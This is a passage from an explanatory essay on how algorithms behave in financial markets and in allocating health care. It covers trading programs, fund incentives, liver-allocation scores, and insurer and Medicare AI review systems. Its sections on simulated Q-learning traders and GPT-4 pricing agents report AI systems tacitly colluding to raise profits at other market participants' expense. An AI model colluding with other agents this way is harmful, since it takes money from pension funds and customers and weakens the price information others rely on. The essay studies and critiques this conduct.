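The forgetting rate, α, determines how much weight the latest round gets, and ρ is how much a dollar in the next round is worth today. The main simulations used 0.01 for α and 0.95 for ρ. Suppose a program's estimate for ordering 400 shares is $34,000. It places the order and earns $1,600, and the best estimate in the new situation is $32,000. The latest evidence therefore suggests a value of 1,600 + 0.95 × 32,000 = $32,000, and the estimate falls slightly:

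0.99 × 34,000 + 0.01 × 32,000 = $33,980

The program places either the order with the highest estimate or one picked at random to test the result. It picks at random nearly all the time at first and hardly ever by the end. It has no description of the market, cannot communicate with other programs and has no information about who they are.

### Punishment that nobody planned

When there was little noise and many information-insensitive investors, two such programs reached a Δ of about 0.75. They used a price-trigger strategy, placing small orders after a moderate price move and large ones after a big move. Green and Porter described such strategies in 1984 for rational firms that can't observe what their rivals are doing. If one firm cheats, the others can tell from the price, and all of them compete hard for a while.

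The programs reach nearly the same pattern in stages, although they can't reason about cheating. At first they all experiment by ordering at random. Large orders do better on average against random rivals, so each program comes to favour them. As the experimenting dies down, the programs all place large orders at once, prices follow the news closely, and profits fall to the competitive level. Each program then lowers its estimate of what large orders earn.

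Occasionally the programs all happen to place small orders, and the next round begins after a moderate price move. In this situation, a large order earns a good profit once but leads straight back to hard competition, so the programs' estimate of its value keeps falling. Their estimate for a small order barely changes because they seldom try one. Eventually the large order's estimate drops below the small order's, and the programs switch to small orders. This keeps price moves moderate, so the situation recurs, and higher profits reinforce the choice. After a big price move, however, large orders still have the highest estimate, so the programs place them, which serves as the punishment.

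In the example, A gains $200 by ordering 400 shares while B orders 300. In each round of hard competition that follows, A earns $200 less than if it had held back. One such round costs A $190 in today's terms, which isn't enough to deter it, but two full rounds cost about $370. In the simulations, the punishment also lasted about two rounds, but was much weaker in the second.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the price after the programs had finished learning. The programs didn't react to a tiny change, but medium, large and very large changes all led to a similar burst of bigger orders in the next round, as one would expect if the programs were responding to a threshold. The researchers also ran the simulation with the last price hidden from the programs, and Δ fell to zero. This is strong evidence that, inside the simulation, the programs were using prices to discipline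 one another.

The strategy fails if prices don't reveal what the speculators did. Heavy noise trading hides their orders, and a shortage of information-insensitive investors does too. In the second case, the market maker concentrates on inferring the asset's true value from the orders it receives, so speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know. Their orders become so small that the price mostly reflects noise, even when there is little noise trading.

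### Timid traders in noisy markets

In these noisier conditions, the programs still earned more than competitive profits, but without punishing each other. When the researchers forced one program to place a bigger order for one round, it made money at the other's expense, and the other did not respond.

The cause is an error in learning. Suppose A is buying, and noise traders happen to buy 500 shares in the same round, which adds another $5 to the price. A earns $2,000 less than usual on an order of 400 shares, but only $1,500 less on an order of 300. If the noise traders sell 500 shares instead, A earns more than usual by the same amounts. Good and bad luck cancel out over time, but A may not place enough large orders for that to happen. After a run of bad luck, its estimate for the large order drops below its estimate for the small order, so it stops placing large orders and never corrects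 the estimate. After a run of good luck, it keeps placing large orders until the estimate comes back down.

Luck affects the results of large orders more, so the programs are more likely to stop placing them. Once all the programs place smaller orders, they share higher profits, much as a cartel would. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the price-trigger kind collusion through "artificial intelligence".

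Faster forgetting makes the error worse. With a forgetting rate of 0.01, a result from 100 updates ago still counts 37% as much as the latest one. With a rate of 0.1, it counts for almost nothing, so a short run of bad luck can outweigh long experience. When the researchers set the rate close to zero, most of the extra profit disappeared.

That suggests a remedy, since a firm could buy a better program and take money from its timid rivals. Dou and colleagues doubt that firms would do so, because the rivals would then upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. When they let the programs choose their own forgetting rates, the programs all settled on high ones. But that result doesn't show that a hedge fund would keep crude software when a better version would immediately raise its profits. I would not expect such restraint to last long among firms that employ people to look for this kind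 of advantage.

More noise weakens the price-trigger kind of collusion, because prices reveal less, and strengthens the kind that comes from timidity. Collusion was therefore strongest in very quiet and very noisy markets. Giving future profits more weight in the programs' objectives strengthened punishment but had almost no effect on timidity, which doesn't depend on any threat.

### Who pays, and what happens to prices

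In markets with two speculators and many information-insensitive investors, the speculators' profits come from whoever trades with them. On average, the market maker roughly breaks even.

| Noise trading | Two speculators together | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +108 | −108 | about 0 |
| High | +108 | −88 | −20 |
| Very high | +109 | +16 | −125 |

Collusion causes only a small part of these losses. In the low-noise market, the speculators earned 108, about 10% more than the roughly 98 they would have earned by competing. Collusion therefore accounts for about 10 of the investors' losses, and they lose the rest because the speculators know more than they do. A pension fund might reasonably accept that loss as the price of a hedge, but it gets nothing in return for the extra 10 it loses to collusion.

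The damage to prices may matter more, because people who never trade the asset also rely on its price to judge what something is worth. In the example, the asset is worth $112, and its price reaches $108 under competition but would reach only $106 under a cartel. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of the speculators' orders by that of the noise traders' orders. If λ stays the same, cutting each speculator's order from 400 to 300 shares reduces this measure by 44%, and cutting it to 350 reduces it by 23%, so a modest rise in profit can come with a much larger loss of information.

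In the study, raising the number of competing speculators from two to nine made prices more informative and reduced mispricing in both quiet and noisy markets.

### Is this collusion, and could it happen?

Aaron Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. He counts 322 uses of variants of the word in the Wharton paper, although its abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

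Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. Traders collude if they earn more than competitive profits and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. This definition seems to fit the programs that punish, because their extra profit disappears when they can no longer do so. Brown's argument is better for the timid programs. They pass up profitable trades because they misestimate their value, and it is odd to call that shared error collusion.

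The choice of word matters legally. Dou and colleagues say that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, so it would largely miss programs that had neither. A pension fund trading against the programs loses the same amount whether or not they communicated or shared an intent.

A more serious doubt is whether real trading programs would ever learn to behave like this. Yang (2025), a finance economist who discussed the paper at a workshop, asks whether firms train programs for as long as the simulations ran, whether market conditions stay the same during training, and whether there is enough data. The simulations ran until every program's strategy had not changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during American trading hours, the shortest run would take more than three years and the longest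 about 8,500. A firm could train its program faster in a simulator, but the simulator would have to include rivals that learn in the same way.

Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that real trading programs may not rely on Q-learning. They chose simple learners partly to make collusion harder. When they gave the programs more information about past prices and orders, price-trigger collusion became stronger. The results also held when the market maker used Q-learning and when the two speculators had different forgetting rates. These checks suggest that the result doesn't depend on one delicate setting, but they don't address Yang's point about changing conditions, since the market's basic rules stayed fixed throughout. According to Dou and colleagues, the paper was still under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

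Yang also points to other simulations in which Q-learning programs tended to make safe choices. In one, market makers failed to undercut each other's prices, which is bad for investors. In another, by Yang himself, speculators attacked a currency less often and so didn't set off a crisis. The same tendency can therefore hurt or protect the rest of the market.

Evidence that trading algorithms cooperate in real financial markets is thin. Gary Gensler said as SEC chair that high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input, but his remark isn't a measurement. Dou and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that linked pricing algorithms to higher prices. But petrol stations post their prices publicly, so their algorithms can monitor rivals far more easily than a trader can infer a hedge fund's orders from a noisy market price.

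Language models might collude sooner than algorithms that need millions of rounds of practice, because they already have some knowledge of markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached above-competitive prices in simulated markets, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high prices went. Those agents were selling products, not trading securities. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, put language models into a simulated stock market and found that they generally followed the strategies in their instructions. If models trading in real markets do the same, an operator's instructions may affect their behaviour more than anything they learn from each other, and investigators would have those instructions as a written record.

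### The race to be first

The cost of competition among fast traders is much better documented. High-frequency trading firms use programs that react within millionths of a second. Suppose somebody has offered to sell a share for £10.00, and news arrives that makes the share worth £10.02. Fast traders race to buy it before its owner can cancel the offer, and the first to buy it makes 2p. A slower trader gets nothing, even if it understood the news equally well.

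Two equally fast firms might share £100 a day equally from such races. A faster connection costs £30 a day. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and keeps £70, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they are equally fast again and keep £20 each. Each firm is better off buying the connection whatever the other does, but when both buy it, they spend £60 a day between them and neither gains an advantage. This can happen even if their programs neither learn nor malfunction.

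Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to buy or cancel, because ordinary trading records show only the winners. Each of the largest companies' stocks had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about a fifth of all trading, and the top six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses.

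The average race was worth only about half a tick, a tick being the smallest amount by which a price can change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. That figure indicates how much firms would be willing to spend on speed, but it doesn't measure waste, because part of it is profit for the winners. Traders who post offers protect themselves against losses from these races by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone. The result resembles a tax of about 0.005%, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, which is too little for most savers to notice.

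Exchanges could end most of the races by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them all at once, so that being a few millionths of a second faster would no longer matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. But many exchanges sell fast connections and data feeds to the firms that race, so they have a reason to keep the races going.

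## What does survival in a financial market select for?

A trading firm that loses too many races runs out of money and closes. Long before trading software existed, economists studied such failures and usually concluded that competition takes money from people who use it badly, so those who remain must be good at what they do. If that were right, an investor could trust any trading system that had lasted for years, whatever its makers wanted.

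### Profit as the test

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still driving is on that road. These travellers were lucky, though an observer might call them far-sighted. If somebody moves the petrol stations to another road, different travellers get through, and the traffic shifts to that road even though no driver has changed route.

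Firms also survive by making a profit, whether or not they understand why they make it. Alchian argued that a firm needs to make some profit, not the largest profit possible. It only has to do better than its actual rivals, so it can survive while performing poorly if they perform worse. The cautious trading programs that Dou and colleagues simulated, for example, all passed up profits, and none was penalised for it.

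Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a business that behaves as if it were maximising its expected returns will prosper and expand, while one that doesn't will tend to lose resources. He concluded that economists may assume that firms maximise returns, just as one could predict where leaves grow on a tree by assuming that leaves seek sunlight.

Alchian was more careful about luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A long winning record is therefore weak evidence of skill until we know how many people started. A company that launches 16 funds and picks their shares by tossing coins can expect about one to beat the market four years running.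 It can then close the others and advertise that one.

### What repeated betting rewards

Even without luck of this kind, the strategy with the highest expected return may not be the one that lasts. Suppose a bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The average is 1.05, so a gambler maximises her expected wealth by staking everything in every round. But over many rounds wins and losses come about equally often, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore typically loses about 5% of her wealth a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

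If she stakes only a fraction *f* and keeps the rest, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and a loss by 1 − 0.4f. Over one win and one loss, the result is

(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²

This is largest when 0.1 − 0.4f = 0, so she should stake a quarter of her wealth. Her wealth then grows by a factor of 1.0125 over two rounds, or about 0.6% a round. If she stakes more than half, her wealth typically shrinks, even though every bet is in her favour.

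| Share staked each round | Average wealth after 100 rounds, from £100 | Typical (median) wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £100 | £100 |
| A quarter | £346 | £186 |
| Half | £1,181 | £100 |
| Everything | £13,150 | 52p |

The average in the bottom row comes from a few enormous winners. Only about 14% of the gamblers who stake everything finish with more than they started with. The Kelly rule, named after a 1956 paper by John Kelly, is to choose the stake that gives the fastest expected growth.

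A strategy's average return matters more when its copies win and lose independently. A fund that splits its money evenly among a thousand separate bets each round will grow by close to 5% a round, because the wins and losses offset each other. Copies of one trading program that hold the same shares win and lose together, so they are in the same position as the lone gambler. Lo and Zhao explain that selection under shared risks favours the behaviour with the highest long-run compounded growth.

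A similar difficulty applies to Friedman's firms. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The policy may suit its owners well, but it doesn't give the firm the best chance of surviving.

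### Beliefs and patience

The gambler's odds were fixed, but in a market the odds depend on how other people invest. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) uses a simple economy to show what happens. Suppose that each year two investors, Ann and Ben, can buy a security that pays £1 if the year is wet and another that pays £1 if it is dry. Half of all years are wet. Ann knows this, but Ben thinks 60% are.

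Blume and Easley give their traders logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. Such traders divide their investments in proportion to their beliefs, and a security's price is the average of those beliefs, weighted by wealth. If Ann and Ben start with equal wealth, the wet-year security costs 55p. After a wet year, Ann's share of the wealth is

0.5 × 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.45

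After a dry year it would have been 0.5 × 0.50 / 0.45 = 0.56. This is the same calculation as for the pale moths, with a trader's belief as the fitness and the market price as the average fitness. Evolutionary game theorists call this rule the replicator dynamics. The economist Thomas Norman shows that when traders have logarithmic utility, the rule describes their shares of consumption more generally.

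One wet year and one dry year together multiply Ann's wealth, relative to Ben's, by (0.50/0.60) × (0.50/0.40) = 1.042. She therefore gains on him by about 2% a year, and the price moves towards the correct 50p only because Ben becomes poorer. This correction is slow, since Ann would typically need about 108 years to go from half of the wealth to 90% of it.

In 1992 Blume and Easley studied traders who follow fixed rules about how much to save and what to buy. They proved that if one trader's rule gives her share of the wealth a higher expected growth rate than anyone else's, she eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if she were alone in the market. One such rule is to save at least as much as anyone else and bet according to the true probabilities. Some rational people would invest differently because of their attitude to risk, and they can lose all their money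 to people who follow irrational rules.

Their 2006 theorem reached a different conclusion about risk. It assumes complete markets, in which people can buy a security for every possible event, and it lets traders decide for themselves how much to save. In this setting a trader's attitude to risk has no effect on whether she survives. What matters is an index:

Survival index = log(patience) − error in beliefs

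Patience is how much a trader values consumption next year compared with the same consumption now. The error is the average, over what actually happens, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one. For Ben it is

0.5 × log(0.50/0.60) + 0.5 × log(0.50/0.40) = 0.020

Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market ends up consuming almost nothing. Suppose Ann's patience is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, so she spends 5% of her wealth each year and he spends 2%. Her index is −0.051 and his is −0.041, so Ben eventually owns nearly everything even though he is wrong about the weather, and the price settles at 60p.

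Ben's attitude to risk does not affect whether he survives in the market. He is sure that about 60% of years will be wet in the long run, so he regards a future in which only half are wet as practically impossible. He gives up his consumption in that future to have more in the futures he expects, but only half the years turn out to be wet. A more cautious person with the same belief would make the same mistake.

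The theorem requires the economy's total resources to stay within bounds, and its conclusion can fail if they grow too fast. It can also fail in incomplete markets, where optimists may push the price of an asset so high that sensible investors rightly choose to spend more now and save less. Those investors then fall behind the optimists and disappear from the market.

The economists Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner argued in the 1960s that better forecasters would accumulate wealth and bring prices closer to true values. These results show that this holds in complete markets if the best forecasters are also at least as patient as everyone else, but not in general. They also show that the market doesn't always punish irrationality or always favour one attitude to risk.

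In 2002, Blume and Easley examined a further problem with Friedman's inference about firms. Prices determine which firms are most profitable, but prices also depend on which firms have the capital. Selection may therefore never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way. Tjalling Koopmans suspected this in the 1950s, and said that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should assume the selection and not its supposed result. Alchian's weaker claim is largely unaffected, because he said only that survivors do better than their actual rivals.

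Survival is also a poor measure of how well the market has served Ann. When she disappears from the market because she would rather spend her money sooner, she has got what she wanted. Ben's ruin in the first example is worse because it follows from an error, even though he agreed to every trade. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge financial markets when people's beliefs differ, and describes circumstances that favour restricting what people can trade.

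### Strategies that live off one another

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably profit from it. But if looking for mispriced shares were unprofitable, nobody would look, and nothing would keep prices accurate. The economist Andrew Lo proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis in 2004 partly to deal with such tensions. Under this hypothesis, a market's efficiency results from evolution and varies over time. Investors follow rules of thumb and adjust them by trial and error, and those who do badly enough leave. When many investors pursue the same opportunity, it disappears, and it may come back after they leave or conditions change.

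Stated so broadly, the hypothesis would fit almost any history of prices. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, turn a related idea into a model with numbers. They treat a trading strategy as a species and the money invested in it as the species' population. Profits are reinvested, so successful strategies grow. The model has one stock, one bond and three strategies:

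- Value investors estimate what the stock is worth from its dividends, and buy when the price is lower.
- Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling.
- Noise traders are like those in Dou and colleagues' market, and here they stand for non-professional investors.

At one point the three are in balance. Noise traders have 43% of the money, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%, and all three earn about 2.05% a year, about the same as somebody who just holds the stock. Scholl and colleagues then calculated how a small increase in the money behind one strategy would affect the returns of each. Ecologists use a similar table, called a community matrix, to record how species affect one another's growth. Some of the entries are below. A positive number means that the second strategy earns more when the first grows.

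| Strategy that grows → strategy affected | Near the balance | When value investors have 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Noise traders → value investors | +26.6 | +8.9 |
| Trend followers → value investors | +22.4 | −1.9 |
| Value investors → trend followers | +15.2 | +6.9 |
| Trend followers → trend followers | −19.3 | −9.7 |

Near the balance point, each strategy gains when either of the others grows. This is because a strategy that attracts too much money distorts prices, and the others can profit from the distortion. But when value investors have most of the money, trend followers act like predators, gaining when value investors grow and harming them in return. How two strategies affect each other therefore depends on how much money each has.

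The strategies also form a food chain. *Market force, ecology and evolution* (Farmer, 2002) describes a web of who profits from whom, in which money flows from the market's ordinary users to successful speculators. In the later model, when the market is near the balance, noise traders are at the bottom, value investors profit from them, and trend followers are at the top. The users may get something in return. *Toward a Theory of Marginally Efficient Markets* describes producers and speculators as symbiotic, with the speculators unintentionally providing a service.

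On average, the market in the model drifts towards the balance, but individual runs wander a long way from it. After 200 simulated years, the strategies' shares of the wealth were often more than 20% away from their balanced values. Luck hides the differences in skill that selection needs. One common measure of a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of those returns. The number of years needed to show that one strategy is better than another is roughly

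Years = (s / difference in Sharpe ratios)²

Here *s* is the number of standard deviations required as proof. If *s* is 2 and the difference is 0.1, a fifth of the ratio for holding the American S&P index, the answer is 400 years.

This wandering matters to people who depend on prices. Prices in the model swung most widely when value investors had suddenly lost much of their wealth and trend followers still had plenty. Over one 200-year run, the three strategies' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. No new strategies appear in the model, and it isn't clear whether new ones would calm the market or disturb it further. Researchers have seldom tested such ideas on real markets, because they would need to know who traded with whom.

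### Funds live on their clients' money

So far, a strategy has grown by making money. An investment fund can also grow by attracting it. Most funds charge a percentage of the assets they manage, so their income, and often their survival, depends on both:

Growth in assets = (1 + return) × (1 + net inflow)

A fund grows through returns and inflows, but only the returns go to existing clients. Both would reward the same behaviour if inflows tracked how well a fund served its clients, but inflows to top performers tend to be larger than outflows from poor ones. Anybody can buy into a fund after a good year, while only existing clients can leave after a bad one.

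Suppose there are 100 index funds, which follow the market, and 100 gambling funds, each with $100 million. In a year when the index is flat, half of the gambling funds gain 9% and half lose 11%. The winners then attract new money worth 30% of their assets, while clients withdraw 10% of the losers' assets. No money flows into or out of the index funds.

| | Winning gambling funds | Losing gambling funds | Average |
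|---|---|---|---|
| Return | +9% | −11% | −1% |
| Assets before flows | $109m | $89m | $99m |
| Assets after flows | $141.7m | $80.1m | $110.9m |

The gambling strategy has lost its clients 1% on average, yet its share of all the money has risen from 50% to nearly 53%. This does not depend on a few lucky funds, because a fund with one winning year and one losing year grows by about 6.5% a year, while a client who stays in it loses about 1.5% a year. The growth-optimal strategy for the fund is therefore a bad bet for the client.

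In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, Chevalier and Ellison (1997) looked for this conflict among American share funds from 1982 to 1992. They estimated how inflows responded to performance and worked out when a fund would gain by taking more or less risk. This depended on how the fund had done so far that year, so they compared its holdings in September with those in December. They found that funds did change their risk late in the year, in the direction that would bring in more money.

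Investors may have good reason to react so unevenly. *How Investors Interpret Past Fund Returns* points out that funds drop strategies that fail, so a bad year is less informative about a fund's future than a good one. Some economists have argued that the unevenness comes from how researchers measure flows, although others still find it with the alternative measure.

The incentive also seems to have weakened. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found that before 2000, poor performers took more risk towards the end of the year, but that this stopped afterwards, and that risk-shifting fell as inflows came to respond more evenly to performance. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* found that both the best and the worst performers took more risk than those in the middle, and identified managers' fear of losing their jobs as an important cause.

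These studies show less than the arithmetic of the gambling funds might suggest. Taking more risk in December doesn't by itself lower a client's average return, though it may expose her to risk she didn't choose. The changes in risk are also evidence that managers respond to an incentive, which is a conflict of interest rather than selection. Selection would be at work if managers never changed their strategies and those with risky strategies grew because they attracted more money.

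### What would show this for AI-run funds

These studies examined funds run by people. To find out whether harmful strategies spread in the same way among AI-run funds, researchers would need a record of every program companies had launched, including those since closed, and of the traits each version had inherited, such as a tendency to raise risk after a poor half-year. They would then have to separate each program's growth into returns and inflows, and check whether programs with a given trait gathered more assets while giving their clients worse returns. They would also need to know how much of any change came from money moving between existing programs and how much from engineers rewriting them.

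A measure of clients' returns should deduct fees, compare the result with a cheap fund of similar risk, and weight each year by the amount invested. The weighting matters because so many clients invest after a good year. A winning fund in the example earns its clients $9 million on $100 million. If it then loses 11% on $141.7 million, they lose $15.6 million, which leaves them $6.6 million worse off overall, even before fees.

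A single fund's record would be far too short, as the 400-year calculation shows. Researchers could pool the records of hundreds of funds, but if many of them ran on the same model, they would tend to rise and fall together and provide much less evidence than the same number of independent funds would. Regulators are probably best placed to collect the data, since they can ask for the records of closed funds, which companies have little reason to publish.

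## Whom do systems that allocate care and work serve?

Software now helps decide whether to approve a patient's injection and which driver gets a passenger through an app. These patients and drivers have much less choice than an investor, who can take her money elsewhere if she distrusts her fund.

Systems that allocate care and work share a common structure. The software scores each claimant for something scarce, such as nurses' time, and a cut-off determines who gets it. An organisation pays for the result or profits from it.

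Suppose a hospital has 30 places in an extra-care scheme and 1,000 patients who might benefit. It ranks the patients by score and takes the top 30. If the scores are wrong, the wrong people get the places, but the hospital still fills all 30. In contrast, an insurer that uses a cut-off has no fixed number of refusals, and each refusal saves it money. The insurer can therefore gain from a strict cut-off even if its scores rank everyone correctly.

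### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems buy software that finds patients with complex illnesses, so they can offer those patients extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used program. According to slides on the study from SCAN Health Plan, an American insurer, the program scored 70 million patients a year.

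The program forecast how much each patient's care would cost. Billing records make cost easy to measure, and care for very ill people usually costs a lot. But cost also depends on how much care a patient receives. Black patients in the United States have had less access to care on average, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 a year to the costs of a patient who gets all the care she needs, but only $1,500 to the costs of one who misses a quarter of that care. If patients qualify for extra help at a predicted cost of $8,000, the first patient qualifies with four illnesses. The second needs six, because five bring her predicted cost to only $7,500. Both forecasts are right, so forecasting costs more accurately wouldn't help the second patient.

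The study found this pattern in real records. At the score that automatically put patients forward for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The white patients who would have lost their places were, on the whole, healthier than the Black patients who would have gained them.

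The researchers then worked with the program's maker on a new version that predicted a combination of illness and cost. Among patients with equal scores, changing the prediction target reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%, without requiring a more sophisticated model.

The maker's willingness to look for a better objective suggests an honest oversight more than a conflict of interest. But that willingness doesn't show how many hospitals adopted the new version, and some could have had a reason to keep the old one. A hospital that hopes to save money by looking after its most expensive patients may want to know who will be expensive.

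Soon after the study appeared, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, either to show that the program didn't discriminate or to stop using it. A 2024 federal rule barred health providers and insurers from discriminating through such tools and required them to look for tools that use race as an input. That search alone would have missed this program, because it didn't use race.

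### A ranking that measures need directly

The American system for allocating donated livers shows that a score can serve claimants rather well. Since 2002 it has ranked most adult patients by how likely they are to die within three months without a transplant. The original formula, called MELD, used three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that a failing liver doesn't clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. A man with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 22.

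The earlier rules gave more weight to time on the waiting list and to a stay in intensive care, which gave hospitals a way to move their patients up. In the first year of the new ranking, slightly fewer patients died waiting or became too ill for surgery, while survival after transplants held steady. Transplants rose by about a tenth, though this may be due more to the supply of organs than to the formula. Comparing one year with the next can't rule out other causes of the fall in deaths either, but one would expect deaths to fall when livers go to the patients closest to dying.

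Even this formula used a poor proxy for kidney function. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average. A woman whose kidneys work as badly as the man's might have a reading of 1.2 instead of 1.5, which would give her a score of 20 and put her behind him in the queue. Since 2023 a revised formula has added 1.33 points for women, among other changes. The network that runs the ranking doesn't earn more by putting one patient above another, so it had no financial reason to defend the old version.

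### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans have a financial interest in how much care their members receive. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people over 65, pays these insurers a set amount for each member. If a member leaves a nursing home a week earlier, her insurer keeps the money it would have spent on that week.

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with earlier ones.

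An estimate like this could be accurate on average and still be a bad limit. Suppose half of the patients with a certain kind of hip fracture need 10 days in a nursing home and half need 24, for an average of 17. An insurer that stopped paying after 17 days would save nothing on the first group and would cut off everyone in the second group a week early.

According to the lawsuit, patients win about nine in ten of their appeals against these denials, but only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 90% reversal rate can't be treated as the program's error rate, though critics often use it that way, because nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials and patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal. The low appeal rate may matter more. Even if all 10,000 denials were wrong, the insurer would have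 to reverse only 18, so appeals would give it almost no reason to correct the program.

UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide that helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the claims still before the court concern whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions.

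UnitedHealth wanted the court to look first at a few named patients and to consider wider evidence only if their claims survived. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 it also ordered the company to hand over a broad set of documents about its use of AI in handling claims, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Those documents could show how often staff departed from the program's estimate, which would be better evidence than either side's description.

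In August the parties were still arguing about which defences UnitedHealth could raise. The patients want to recover what they say they overpaid for insurance. UnitedHealth wants to argue that they can't challenge premiums that insurers have filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that UnitedHealth could have raised this defence months earlier. The court had not yet ruled on whether the central allegation is true.

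### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, has seldom required them to get approval before treating a patient. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to request approval for certain treatments or else accept a review before Medicare pays. The list of treatments in this pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), includes steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI.

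The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has a reasonable case for checking these treatments. Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they provide more treatment, so they have a conflict of interest too. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from the health research group KFF showing that average spending per service on skin substitutes rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent in 2024 on the treatments included in WISeR.

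However, reviews may not be the best answer to that problem. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* points out that prior approval does not directly affect prices, and that CMS has separately standardised what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide.

The most disputed part of WISeR is how CMS pays the companies. CMS reimburses Medicare's usual contractors for the cost of their reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR's contractors instead receive a share of "averted expenses". According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for each refusal that stands by taking the region's average spending on the treatment, applying a discount and a payment rate, and adjusting the result for the quality of the company's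 work.

HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the Medicare pilot, reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to Deny Medicare Patients Care* that companies can keep up to 25% of the savings. It also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

The quality adjustment is meant to counter that incentive, but it may be too small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. Suppose each refusal that stands earns a contractor $200. A careful contractor refuses 1,000 requests that break Medicare's rules and earns $200,000. A careless one refuses those 1,000 plus 500 requests that meet the rules.

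| | Careful contractor | Careless contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals that stand | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals that stand because doctors give up | 0 | 250 |
| Wrong refusals that doctors get reversed | 0 | 250 |
| Payment before the quality adjustment | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Payment after a 10% reduction for low quality | $200,000 | $225,000 |
| Cost of handling the reversals, at $20 each | $0 | $5,000 |
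| Left over | $200,000 | $220,000 |

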